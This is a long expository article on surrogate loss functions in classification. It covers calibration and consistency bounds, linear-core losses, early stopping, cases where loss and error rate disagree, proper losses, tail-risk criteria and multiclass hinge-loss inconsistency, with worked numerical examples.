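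For two labels and a loss that depends only on the margin, calibration and uniform calibration are equivalent. The difference H⁻(η) − H(η) is continuous in η and positive whenever η ≠ 1/2, so it has a positive minimum over all η with |2η − 1| ≥ ε. Other targets need a separate check. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020), for example, considers classifiers that must withstand small deliberate changes to their inputs, and uses Steinwart's functions both to test whether a surrogate is calibrated and to relate the two excesses.

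### Why smooth losses have a square-root rate

The bounds for the truncated quadratic, exponential and logistic losses shrink roughly like the square root of the surrogate excess. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves the same rate for any φ that is convex and twice continuously differentiable, with a negative slope and a positive second derivative at zero. For such φ, there are positive constants c and C such that cθ² ≤ ψ(θ) ≤ Cθ² for all small enough θ. The lower bound on ψ means the target excess is at most of the order of the square root of the surrogate excess, and the upper bound means no better rate holds for all distributions.

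A short calculation gives the idea of the proof. Take an input where |2η − 1| = θ, and let a be the size of a score with the right sign. Near zero, the conditional surrogate risk is approximately

φ(0) − θ|φ′(0)|a + ½φ″(0)a².

The linear term rewards a move towards the right label, but only in proportion to θ, while the curvature φ″(0) makes any move costly. The best score is about θ|φ′(0)|/φ″(0), which is itself small. It lowers the risk by about

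θ² · φ′(0)² / (2φ″(0)).

This is ψ(θ) for small θ. It equals θ²/2 for the logistic and exponential losses and θ² for the truncated quadratic, as in the table. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so the conditional risk falls linearly until the score reaches 1, and the total reduction is θ.

Parts of this were known, since Bartlett and colleagues had shown that a loss that is flatter near zero gives a better bound. Mao and colleagues credit Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) with proving that a class of smooth losses can do no better than a square-root rate, and that consistent piecewise-linear losses have linear rates. Mao and colleagues' own theorem requires weaker conditions and adds the matching guarantee in the other direction. They also extend the result to more than two labels. This extension covers cross-entropy with a softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, so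 the square-root rate applies to the loss that most neural network classifiers minimize.

### Less label noise gives a better rate

The worst cases behind these bounds have η(x) close to one half, as in the example where every input had η = 0.6. If few inputs are so ambiguous, the same surrogate excess guarantees a lower error rate. A condition that Mammen and Tsybakov introduced in 1999 makes this precise. It requires constants c and β ≥ 0 such that, for every ε > 0,

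P(0 < |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ ε) ≤ c·ε^β.

A larger β means fewer inputs whose class probability is near one half, and β = 0 imposes no restriction. Bartlett and colleagues prove a sharper version of the ψ inequality under this condition. For losses whose ψ grows like θ², the target excess is at most a constant times the surrogate excess raised to the power (β + 1)/(β + 2). The exponent rises from 1/2 at β = 0 towards 1 as β grows.

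The proof splits the inputs at a threshold for |2η − 1|. Mistakes below the threshold add little to the target excess, because such inputs are rare and each mistake on them increases the error only slightly. Above the threshold, the surrogate excess per unit of target excess is at least ψ(threshold)/threshold. Choosing the threshold to balance the two parts gives the exponent.

Suppose, for instance, that η(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which corresponds to β = 1, and that we train with the truncated quadratic loss. For a given surrogate excess, the target excess is largest when the mistakes are on the inputs with |2η − 1| below some t. These mistakes add t²/2 to the target excess and at least t³/3 to the surrogate excess. If the surrogate excess is 0.02, t is at most 0.39 and the target excess is at most 0.077, about half the 0.14 in the table. If the surrogate excess is 0.0002, the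 target excess is at most 0.0036, a quarter of the 0.014 in the table.

The patients are an extreme case because η stays away from one half, with |2η − 1| equal to 0.8 for symptom pattern A and 0.4 for pattern B. Under the logistic loss, mislabelling pattern B adds at least 0.4 × ψ(0.4) ≈ 0.033 to the surrogate excess, and mislabelling pattern A adds at least 0.22. Any classifier with a logistic excess below 0.033 therefore makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier. At an excess of 0.02, the general bound allowed an error rate of 38%, but on this distribution the error rate is 18%.

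We benefit from low noise without knowing β or changing the loss. But to quote the better bound, we must assume a value for β, and we rarely know how η(x) is distributed in real data. Low noise doesn't improve the rate for the hinge loss, because its bound is already linear. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) extends the low-noise results to more than two labels.

### Smooth losses with a linear rate

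The hinge loss has a linear rate, but its kink slows down training, so it is not the better choice overall. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, compare the standard guarantees for convex problems. After T steps of gradient descent, the surrogate excess is of order 1/T for a smooth loss, but only 1/√T for the hinge loss. Passing 1/T through a square-root bound gives 1/√T, and a linear bound leaves the hinge loss's 1/√T at the same order, so the two kinds of loss have the same worst-case rate. A smooth loss with a linear bound would be ideal.

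Since only the curvature at zero causes the square root, Mohri and Zhong keep the loss straight near zero and bend it further out. One of their linear-core surrogates is

- φ(m) = 2 − m for margins from −1 to 1,
- φ(m) = e^(1 − m) for margins above 1,
- φ(m) = 2 + e^(−1 − m) for margins below −1.

The pieces meet with the same value and slope of −1, so the loss is convex and continuously differentiable. For an input with |2η − 1| = θ, a score of 0 gives a conditional risk of 2, and a score of magnitude 1 with the right sign gives ½(1 + θ)·1 + ½(1 − θ)·3 = 2 − θ. The second risk is lower by θ, so ψ(θ) is at least θ. This gives a linear bound, in which the target excess is at most the surrogate excess. Minimizing over all scores gives the exact value, ψ(θ) = θ + 1 − √(1 − θ²), which is the sum of the ψ-transforms of the hinge and exponential losses.

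This does not contradict the square-root theorem, which requires a positive second derivative at zero. (The paper's introduction attributes the slow rate of the logistic loss to "vanishing curvature", but its later discussion correctly identifies nonzero curvature as the cause.)

Mohri and Zhong describe their family as the first explicit smooth convex losses with linear bounds of this kind, but there is a much older example, at least for two labels. Bartlett and colleagues analyse the loss of distance-weighted discrimination, a method that Marron and Todd proposed in 2002. With its constant set to 1, this loss is 2 − m for margins m up to 1 and 1/m for larger margins. It is convex and continuously differentiable, and Bartlett and colleagues report a ψ proportional to θ. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that Cao and colleagues (2025) derived a two-label loss of the same shape by another route.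 Mohri and Zhong contribute a general recipe, with explicit losses and linear bounds for many labels and for structured outputs such as sequences of tags.

Their experiments support the theory to different degrees. In the first, every input has η = 1/2 + δ, and they compute the excess error and the excess surrogate loss exactly for δ between 0.0001 and 0.1. The excess error grows linearly with the excess surrogate loss for the linear-core losses, and as its square root for the logistic loss. This illustrates the theorem but does not test it, since no model is trained. When they vary the width of the straight part, the relation stays linear for half-widths from 0.1 to 5, but at a half-width of 0.00001 the curve coincides with the logistic one. In theory even this tiny core gives a linear bound, but with a constant of 100,000, so the linear behaviour would appear only at much smaller δ.

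In a second experiment, Mohri and Zhong train ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They corrupt between 20% and 60% of the training labels, mostly on ambiguous images. The linear-core loss gives higher test accuracy than cross-entropy at every noise level, by 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points. With 30% noise, its accuracy is 80.5%, compared with 77.8% for cross-entropy. The results have no error bars. The comparison also leaves out the hinge loss, which has the same constant slope near zero, so it is unclear whether the smoothing contributed anything.

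Mohri and Zhong attribute the gain to the constant gradient, which they think stops the network from adjusting its decision boundary to fit wrong labels. Their measurements only partly fit this explanation. Late in training, mislabelled examples had gradients between 0.6 and 1.0 under cross-entropy and almost exactly 1.0 under the linear-core loss, so the new loss did not reduce these examples' absolute weight. Robustness to wrong training labels is also separate from the rate in the bound.

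The largest differences are in speed. On a part-of-speech tagging task with the number of tags artificially raised to 4,000, a network reached 83% accuracy in 4.5 seconds with the linear-core loss and in about 78 seconds with a conditional random field, a standard method for sequences. Training with the linear-core loss is faster here because each step uses a sample of tag pairs instead of all 16 million pairs at each position. The linear bound does not contribute to this speedup.

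### Does training get near the minimum?

All these bounds depend on the surrogate excess, which we cannot measure on real data. We can estimate a network's average logistic loss from held-out examples, but the lowest possible value depends on the unknown η(x). If the average loss is 0.30, the excess could be anything between 0 and 0.30.

When the loss is very low, simpler arguments give tighter bounds than the ψ-transform. If the average logistic loss on new data is 0.02, the excess logistic loss is at most 0.02, and the ψ-transform bounds the excess error rate by 0.20. But the logistic loss divided by ln 2 is never below the zero-one loss, so the error rate itself is at most 0.02/ln 2 ≈ 0.03. Counting mistakes on held-out examples measures the error rate even more directly. The ψ-transform is useful for comparing losses and for proving that a training method converges to the Bayes risk,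 but much less useful for certifying one particular classifier.

Proving such convergence for neural networks requires showing that gradient descent drives the surrogate excess towards zero, even though the problem is not convex. Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) proved this in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* for shallow networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They train with the logistic loss on a general distribution whose Bayes risk need not be zero. If training stops early enough, both the logistic risk and the error rate come arbitrarily close to their minimum values, and the network's predicted probabilities approach the true η(x). The required numbers of training steps, examples and units grow with a measure of the complexity of η(x).

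Stopping early matters because a large enough model can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Ji and colleagues show that when each input is a single number, any classifier with a certain local interpolation property (roughly, one that reproduces the training labels in small neighbourhoods) is inconsistent, but they do not prove that early stopping is necessary.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows a sharper contrast for a simpler model, a linear classifier with more parameters than training examples. The labels follow a logistic model with some noise. Early-stopped gradient descent is consistent for both the logistic risk and the error rate. Gradient descent run to its limit has an unbounded logistic risk, although its error rate may still converge to the Bayes risk.

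These two outcomes are compatible because scaling up all the scores changes no decision. Once the classifier gets every training label right, scaling up its scores lowers the training loss further. But on new data some scores have the wrong sign, and the logistic loss on those examples grows in proportion to the size of the score. The surrogate excess can therefore increase without limit while the error rate stays the same. ψ then gives no useful bound, even if the classifier is good, because a small surrogate excess is sufficient but not necessary for a low error rate.

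Neither result covers the deep networks people train in practice. For those networks, it is still an assumption that training ends near the lowest possible surrogate risk.

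## Does a consistent surrogate rank classifiers as the target does?

Consistency concerns scoring functions whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum. In practice, people often compare classifiers whose surrogate risk is still well above the minimum, such as two checkpoints of one training run, and keep the one with the lower average surrogate loss. Consistency does not guarantee that this classifier also has the lower error rate.

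Take a single input with η = 0.6, where +1 is the better label.

| Score | Label | Error rate | Logistic risk | Hinge risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.704 | 1.02 |
| 0.405 (logistic minimizer) | +1 | 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.92 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.4 | 1.249 | 1.60 |

The score −0.1 gives the wrong label, but its logistic risk is much lower than that of the score 3, which gives the right one. A score of 3 corresponds to a 95% probability of the label +1, so the 40% of examples with the label −1 each have a loss of about 3.05. The hinge loss produces the same reversal despite its linear rate.

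Every convex calibrated surrogate has such reversals. Its value grows at least linearly as the margin falls below zero, so at η = 0.6 a large enough positive score has a higher surrogate risk than a score just below zero.

The logistic loss is still consistent because its minimizing score has the right sign, as does every score with an excess below ψ(0.2) ≈ 0.020. The scores −0.1 and 3 have excesses of 0.031 and 0.576, both above that bound.

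The ψ inequality does support some comparisons. If a classifier g has target excess T, any f whose surrogate excess is below ψ(T) has a lower error rate than g. But this guarantee requires f's surrogate risk to be close to the minimum, not just lower than g's.

### When test loss rises and test error falls

Trained networks show the same reversal. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Test cross-entropy and test error both dropped when they lowered the learning rate at epoch 250. Afterwards the cross-entropy rose, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. As in logistic regression without early stopping, growing confidence raises the loss on new examples that the network gets wrong.

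*Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes how a model's error rate can fall while its average loss rises. This happens when the model becomes more confident in the mistakes it already makes, while a few narrowly wrong predictions become narrowly right. Suppose a two-label model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on 70 test examples, 0.45 on 5 and 0.2 on 25. Its error rate is 30% and its average loss is 0.52. If further training moves the 0.45 probabilities to 0.55 and the 0.2 probabilities to 0.05, the error rate falls to 25% and the average loss rises to 0.85.

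*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the cross-entropy risk into two parts. The refinement error is the lowest risk that can be reached by mapping each predicted probability to a new one. The calibration error is the rest of the risk, which the best such mapping would remove.

In the patient example, the best logistic scores are 2.20 for pattern A and −0.85 for pattern B, with a risk of 0.44. Multiplying both scores by five changes no label, so the error rate stays at 18%, but the risk rises to 1.17. A model that gives every patient a 66% probability of illness, the overall rate, has a lower logistic risk than the scaled model, 0.64, although its error rate is 34%. The whole increase from 0.44 to 1.17 is calibration error. Correcting it returns the scaled model's risk to 0.44, so the two models' risks are then in the same order as their error rates.

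Berta and colleagues found that the two parts reached their minima at different epochs during training, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss was a compromise between them. They recommend choosing the epoch by the validation loss after temperature scaling, which multiplies all of a network's scores by the single constant that best fits held-out data. On image datasets, this gave a lower final test loss than choosing by the plain validation loss. On tabular data, it often gave better accuracy as well.

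They also analyse a model in which the two classes are equally common and have Gaussian inputs with opposite means and the same covariance. A linear classifier's error rate and refinement error both depend only on the direction of its weight vector, and the refinement error increases with the error rate. The vector's length affects only the calibration error. So in this model, rescaling removes every disagreement between logistic risk and error rate among classifiers that do better than chance.

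Studies of language models report similar divergences, though with targets further from the training loss. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 5,000 examples for each of four tasks. In every run, validation loss was lowest after about two epochs and then rose until the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while the judged quality of the answers held steady or improved. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that benchmark accuracy kept improving with more epochs while validation loss rose substantially. In both cases the target is the quality of generated answers, so the two-label theorem does not directly apply.

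Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, examine a case closer to classification. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question is the option with the lowest loss, so accuracy depends only on the differences in loss between options. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters for 64 epochs on the same 1.5 billion tokens (word pieces). After the validation loss began to rise, the loss on the correct options rose too, but the loss on the wrong options rose faster, so the gap between them kept widening, and accuracy improved.

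Lower validation loss still often accompanies higher benchmark accuracy. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared a baseline with seven variants that had lower validation loss, and all seven had higher average accuracy on five benchmarks. The variants ranked differently by loss than by accuracy, but this may be noise, since the models were small and individual scores varied a lot.

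In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), the epoch with the lowest validation loss was also among the best for pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 sampled programs passes all tests. One likely reason is that pass@100 depends on how a model spreads probability over different programs, so overconfidence can lower it without changing accuracy.

### One surrogate, many targets

The minimizer of the logistic risk contains more information than we need to minimize the error rate. We can recover η exactly from the score ln(η/(1 − η)), then use it to choose the best label for any relative weighting of the two kinds of mistake.

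Let a false alarm cost c and a missed illness cost 1 − c. Calling a patient ill has an expected cost of c(1 − η), and calling the patient healthy costs (1 − c)η. "Ill" is therefore the cheaper label whenever η > c. Pattern B has η = 0.3:

| Costs | Threshold on η | Expected cost of "ill" | Expected cost of "healthy" | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | healthy |
| A miss costs four times as much | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.24 | ill |

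The same trained function gives both answers because only the cut-off applied to its scores changes, from 0 to ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. Pattern B's score of −0.85 lies between these cut-offs. When training is over all measurable functions, the logistic loss is consistent for every such target, each with its own threshold. Consistency alone therefore does not identify the error rate, or any other cost ratio, as the target of logistic regression.

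A loss on predicted probabilities is proper if its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals η. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) expresses any proper loss that is zero for perfect predictions as a weighted sum, or strictly an integral, of the cost-weighted errors for all thresholds c between 0 and 1. The weight w(c) is 1/(c(1 − c)) for the logistic loss and constant for the squared loss. The zero-one loss has all its weight at c = 1/2.

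For the logistic loss, we can check this directly. Suppose the label is +1 and the predicted probability is p. The prediction leads to a miss at every threshold above p, and a miss at threshold c costs 1 − c. Adding these costs with their weights gives

∫ (1 − c) · 1/(c(1 − c)) dc from p to 1 = ∫ (1/c) dc from p to 1 = −ln p,

which is the logistic loss written in terms of the predicted probability.

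The formula also explains the example with η = 0.6. A predicted probability p leads to the wrong decision exactly at the thresholds between p and η, and the logistic excess is the weighted total of the extra costs there. The score −0.1 means p = 0.475, which is wrong for thresholds between 0.475 and 0.6, a narrow range that includes 1/2. The score 3 means p = 0.953, which is wrong for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.953. For instance, if false alarms cost four times as much as misses (c = 0.8), the score 3 gives the wrong decision and −0.1 gives the right one. The score −0.1 has the lower logistic risk because its probability is better over a wider range of cost ratios, although it is worse when both errors cost the same, as the error rate assumes.

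A convex proper loss cannot avoid this by concentrating its weight near 1/2. Reid and Williamson prove that if a loss is proper and convex in the predicted probability, its weight at c = 0.1 is at least 56% of its weight at c = 1/2. They also show that every convex proper loss is strictly proper, which means η is its only minimizer. Such a loss therefore puts weight on errors across the whole range of cost ratios, including those irrelevant to the task.

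The target can also be a ranking metric, such as AUC or NDCG. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and NDCG measures the quality of a ranked list with more weight on its top positions. Pu and colleagues show that both are optimal when the scores order inputs by η, as the logistic minimizer does. Away from the optimum, the two metrics can move in opposite directions. A recommender system may improve its AUC by reordering items far down the list while its top results get worse, which lowers NDCG. Accuracy gives even less information about ranking, because it ignores the order of inputs on the same side of the threshold.

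The hinge minimizer depends only on whether η is above or below 1/2, so it is −1 at both η = 0.3 and η = 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2 on η, these inputs need different labels, but no cut-off on the score can separate them. We would have to retrain with a weighted hinge loss to use that threshold.

### Losses that rank compressed inputs alike

*On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences* (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, 2009) studies a problem in which this extra information does harm. Sensors in different places take measurements but can each send only a few bits to a central computer, which makes the decision. The designer must choose both how to compress the measurements and how to classify the compressed signal. For a fixed compression, any calibrated surrogate leads to the best classifier, but minimising it may still lead to the wrong compression.

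Suppose half of all patients are ill and a clinic can send only one of two test results. Test 1 is positive for 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones. Test 2 is positive for 40% of ill patients and no healthy ones. The table gives the lowest risk that any scoring function can reach using each test's result.

| Loss | Test 1 | Test 2 | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 0.25 | 0.30 | Test 1 |
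| Hinge | 0.50 | 0.60 | Test 1 |
| Logistic | 0.562 | 0.529 | Test 2 |
| Exponential | 0.866 | 0.775 | Test 2 |

Minimizing the logistic risk over both the test and the classifier selects test 2 and gives an error rate of 30%, although 25% was achievable. More data would not help, because these are risks on the true distribution.

Overconfidence doesn't explain the difference in rankings either, because each logistic risk in the table belongs to a perfectly calibrated classifier and so consists entirely of refinement error. The agreement between refinement error and error rate in the Gaussian model of Berta and colleagues therefore doesn't hold in general, and recalibration cannot always make logistic risk rank classifiers in the order of their error rates.

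Nguyen and colleagues call two losses universally equivalent if, on every distribution, they put all compressions in the same order by lowest achievable risk. Their theorem says exactly when this happens. Let H(η) be the lowest conditional surrogate risk at a given η, as before. In these terms, two losses are universally equivalent if and only if one H is a positive multiple of the other plus a linear function of η. (They state the condition through f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are.)

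The linear part makes no difference because the average of η over all compressed signals is the overall share of positive labels, which is the same for every compression. Apart from this linear part, a loss equivalent to the zero-one loss must have an H proportional to min(η, 1 − η). The hinge loss qualifies, since its H is 2·min(η, 1 − η), and its risks in the table are exactly double the error rates. The logistic and exponential losses have a smooth H, so they are not equivalent to the zero-one loss.

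Comparing the two tests shows the effect of the curvature. A positive result on test 2 makes the diagnosis certain, which greatly lowers the logistic risk. When both kinds of error count equally, certainty helps the decision little more than a probability well above one half. It would matter more if the errors were weighted differently or in other populations. For example, if only 30% of patients were ill, the error rate would be 18% with test 2 and 25% with test 1.

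If one compression gives at least as low an error rate as another for every share of positive labels, it also gives at least as low a risk under every margin loss. David Blackwell established this pattern for the zero-one loss in 1951, and Nguyen and colleagues extend it to surrogates. Surrogates can disagree about which compression is better only when each has the lower error rate for some shares of positive labels, as with the two tests.

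A linear rate is not enough for universal equivalence. The linear-core loss of Mohri and Zhong has a linear bound, but its H is the hinge loss's H plus the exponential loss's H, which is curved. Many losses other than the hinge do satisfy universal equivalence, including some that are not convex.

For the hinge loss, Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the excess target risk is at most the excess surrogate risk when the compression and classifier are chosen together. But universal equivalence compares only the lowest risk that any scoring function achieves for each compression. It does not rank individual scoring functions, and the hinge risk was still lower for the score −0.1 than for the score 3.

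### Surrogates without a common ranking

Reid and Williamson judge how well a surrogate minimizes errors by the error rate of the function that minimizes its risk within a given class. Over all measurable functions, strictly proper losses have the same minimizer, η(x), so this criterion ranks them equally. They can differ only in restricted classes, which may not contain η(x).

In their example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every model in the class predicts the probability αx for some α between 0 and 1. They compare two convex proper losses that are mirror images of each other:

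- The first is p − 1 − ln p if the label is +1, and p if it is −1.
- The second is 1 − p if the label is +1, and −p − ln(1 − p) if it is −1.

When η(x) = 1/3 + x/3, the first loss gives α = 1. The predicted label then changes at x = 0.5, which is optimal, and the error rate is 0.417. The second loss gives α = 0.778 and an error rate of 0.423, so the first is slightly better.

The order reverses if the label is +1 exactly when x > 0.8. The first loss gives α = 0.4, so the predicted probability never exceeds one half and the classifier misses every positive example, an error rate of 20%. The second gives α ≈ 0.637, so the predicted label changes at x ≈ 0.785 and the error rate is about 1.5%.

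(Reid and Williamson use η(x) = x² as their contrasting problem and report error rates of 0.358 for the first loss and 0.303 for the second. Those numbers result from changing the label at x = α/2, but αx crosses one half at x = 1/(2α). With that correction the error rates are 0.198 and 0.208, and the first loss is better on both of their problems. The problem with the cut-off at 0.8 supports their conclusion without this error.)

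Neither loss is therefore better in general, and Reid and Williamson conjecture that no convex proper loss is the best surrogate for the error rate on every problem. They discuss Nock and Nielsen's alternative of adapting the surrogate to the data. A learner could try several losses and regularly check the error rates of the resulting classifiers, while accounting for the number of comparisons.

### Replacing the average with the tail

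All of these results use the average surrogate loss. Some training methods instead minimize the largest loss, or the average over the worst cases, to protect against rare but serious failures. Holland (2024) shows in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* that using a calibrated surrogate with these methods can lead to the wrong classifier.

In Holland's example, most inputs are ordinary, a few are outliers, and the class contains only a scoring function f and its negative. Suppose outliers make up 10% of the data. The function f has a margin of 2 on ordinary inputs and −4 on outliers.

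| | f | −f |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 90% |
| Average logistic loss | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| Average over the worst 10% of cases | 4.02 | 2.13 |
| Largest logistic loss | 4.02 | 2.13 |

The classifier f has the lower average loss, but −f, which is wrong nine times out of ten, does better on both tail criteria. A milder alternative is the tilted risk, (1/γ)·ln E[e^(γL)], where L is the loss, E is the average and a larger γ gives more weight to high losses. The tilted risk is lower for f when γ = 1 (1.88 against 2.03), but lower for −f when γ = 2 (2.08 against 2.87).

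The reversal occurs because the surrogate loss weights some mistakes more than others. The zero-one loss takes only two values, so the error rate determines its whole distribution. Holland shows that a classifier with the lowest error rate also minimizes the tilted risk and the worst-case average of the zero-one loss. By contrast, a logistic loss of 4.02 counts for more than one of 2.13, although each represents a single mistake.

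Holland proves that when all measurable functions are available, minimizing the tilted risk leads to the lowest error rate for every convex calibrated margin loss, as do other criteria in which every increase in a loss counts. For the logistic loss, minimizing the tilted risk is the same as minimizing the average of (1 + e^(−m))^γ, where m is the margin. This expression is itself a convex margin loss with a negative slope at zero, so the result also follows directly from the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues.

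Holland's result excludes conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over a fixed share of the worst cases, because CVaR is unaffected by changes in losses outside that share. Suppose a single input has η = 0.2, so 20% of its examples are labelled +1, and we average the logistic loss over the worst 20% of cases. At a score of zero, every case has a loss of ln 2. Any negative score gives the right label but raises the loss on the examples labelled +1, which then make up the entire worst 20%. Any positive score raises the loss on the other 80%, which then contain the worst 20%. The average is therefore lowest at a score of exactly zero, which determines no label, and scores slightly above zero come arbitrarily close to that minimum while being wrong 80% of the time.

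Holland also used several of these criteria to train networks on four image datasets, and chose each method's settings by validation accuracy. For the tilted risk, the setting chosen in every trial was γ = 0, which gives the ordinary average.

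## What does minimizing an inconsistent surrogate achieve?

With two labels, the hinge loss is consistent for the error rate. With three or more classes, one of its most widely used extensions is not. Crammer and Singer proposed this extension in 2001 for support vector machines. The scoring function gives each input one score per class, u₁, …, u_K, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. If the true class is y, the Crammer–Singer loss is

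max(0, 1 − (u_y − the highest score among the other classes)).

This is the ordinary hinge loss applied to the lead of the true class over its closest rival.

Take an input with class probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The best prediction is class 1, which is wrong 60% of the time. Suppose the scores put class 1 ahead of both other classes by m, where m is between 0 and 1. Examples of class 1 then have loss 1 − m and all others have loss 1 + m, so the expected loss is

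0.4(1 − m) + 0.6(1 + m) = 1 + 0.2m.

The expected loss is lowest, at 1, when all three classes tie. Any lead for class 1 raises it, and a lead of m for class 2 or class 3 raises it more, to 1 + 0.4m.

A tie doesn't identify class 1, and no rule for reading the scores could, because the same tie is optimal when class 2 or class 3 has probability 0.4 instead. Scores near the tie can also favor a less probable class. The scores (0, 0.001, 0) have a surrogate risk only 0.0004 above the minimum, but they predict class 2, which is wrong 70% of the time.

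The failure disappears when one class has a probability above one half. Let class i have probability p_i and lead its closest rival by g. Examples of class i have a loss of at least 1 − g and all others have a loss of at least 1 + g, so the expected loss is at least

p_i(1 − g) + (1 − p_i)(1 + g) = 1 + (1 − 2p_i)g.

If no class has a probability above one half, this expression is never below 1, and a tie achieves 1. If p_i is above one half, the expression falls as the lead g grows, until the loss on class i reaches zero at g = 1. The minimum is 2(1 − p_i), twice the Bayes classifier's error at that input, as for the two-label hinge loss. Putting any other class ahead makes the expression at least 1, so the minimizer picks the right class. With two labels, one always has a probability above one half unless they are equally likely, so the problem first appears with three classes.

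*Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) credits Zhang with this dominant-label condition. The inequality has to be strict because, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, every lead of class 1 from 0 to 1 gives an expected loss of 1, so the minimizers include a tie.

A simulation in *A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction* (2014) shows how an inconsistent surrogate affects trained models. The data had between 3 and 10 classes, none of them dominant, although the most likely class was always at least 0.19 more probable than any other. Models trained with the hinge loss had higher error as the number of classes grew, while those trained with the log loss, or cross-entropy, stayed at the Bayes risk. This is expected, since all the class probabilities can be recovered from the log loss's minimizer.

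### A test for several classes

Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, give a general test for losses that treat all classes alike. Each choice of scores gives one loss for each possible true class. These K losses form a point z in K-dimensional space, and the expected loss is p₁z₁ + … + p_K z_K. Minimizing the expected loss therefore means sliding a flat surface perpendicular to p towards the set of all such points (strictly, its convex hull) until the two touch. The classifier predicts the class with the smallest entry in z.

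Only one direction p touches the set at a smooth point, but many can touch at a corner, and the same prediction has to be right for all of them. Under the Crammer–Singer loss, the tie is the corner (1, 1, 1). Every p without a dominant class touches there, including (0, ½, ½), (½, 0, ½) and (½, ½, 0), and no class is the most likely one in all three.

Tewari and Bartlett call a set of loss vectors admissible if, whenever a boundary point z minimizes expected loss under class probabilities p, every class with the smallest entry in z is also a most likely class under p. They prove that a loss is consistent exactly when the full set and its projections onto the first 2, 3, …, K coordinates are admissible.

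The projections matter when some classes have probability zero. Consider the loss e^(−u_y) with scores constrained to sum to zero and class probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The scores (t, 2t, −3t) give an expected loss of 0.7e^(−t) + 0.3e^(−2t), which approaches its lower bound of zero as t grows. Yet for every positive t, these scores predict class 2 rather than the more probable class 1. The loss is smooth and convex but still inconsistent, because the score of the class that never occurs can fall without limit while both other scores rise.

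Their examples use four ways of building a multiclass loss from a two-label loss φ:

| Loss when the true class is y | φ = hinge | φ = squared hinge | φ = exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest φ(u_y − u_j) over the other classes j (Crammer–Singer) | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Sum of φ(u_y − u_j) over the other classes j (Weston–Watkins) | inconsistent | consistent | consistent |
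| Sum of φ(−u_j) over the other classes j, scores summing to zero (Lee–Lin–Wahba) | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| φ(u_y), scores summing to zero | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |

Every φ in the table is consistent with two labels, but that does not guarantee consistency with more than two. Smoothing φ makes the Weston–Watkins loss consistent but not the Crammer–Singer loss, which still has a corner where scores tie because it takes the maximum over the competing labels.

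### The targets that these losses do fit

The tie at probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 doesn't identify the most likely class, but it is a good answer if the classifier may abstain. Ramaswamy and colleagues study a target loss of 0 for a right class, 1 for a wrong one and ½ for abstaining. At these probabilities, naming class 1 has an expected loss of 0.6, while abstaining has a loss of 0.5. In general, it is best to name a class only if its probability is at least ½.

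The Crammer–Singer loss is exactly twice the abstention loss at a few special scores. If class i leads by 1 and the rest are tied, the Crammer–Singer loss is 0 when the true class is i and 2 otherwise. If all classes are tied, it is 1 whatever the true class.

To use the loss this way, we have to change the link, the rule that turns scores into decisions. The classifier now names the top class only if its lead exceeds a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and otherwise abstains. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that

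abstention excess ≤ Crammer–Singer excess / (2·min(τ, 1 − τ)).

At τ = ½, the excess abstention risk is at most the surrogate excess, a linear bound like that of the two-label hinge loss.

The Weston–Watkins hinge loss is consistent with a different target loss, which Wang and Scott (2020) define in *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions*. This target loss applies to rankings of the classes, with ties allowed. When a ranking has only two groups, its expected loss is the size of the top group minus 1, plus K times the probability that the true class is outside the top group. Enlarging the top group therefore increases the penalty for size but reduces the probability of missing the true class. Rankings with more groups incur a similar penalty at each level.

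Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15:

| Ranking | Loss if the true class is 1, 2, 3 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 and 3 tied | 0, 3, 3 | 1.65 |
| 1, then 2, then 3 | 0, 2, 5 | 1.55 |
| 1 and 2 tied, then 3 | 1, 1, 4 | 1.45 |

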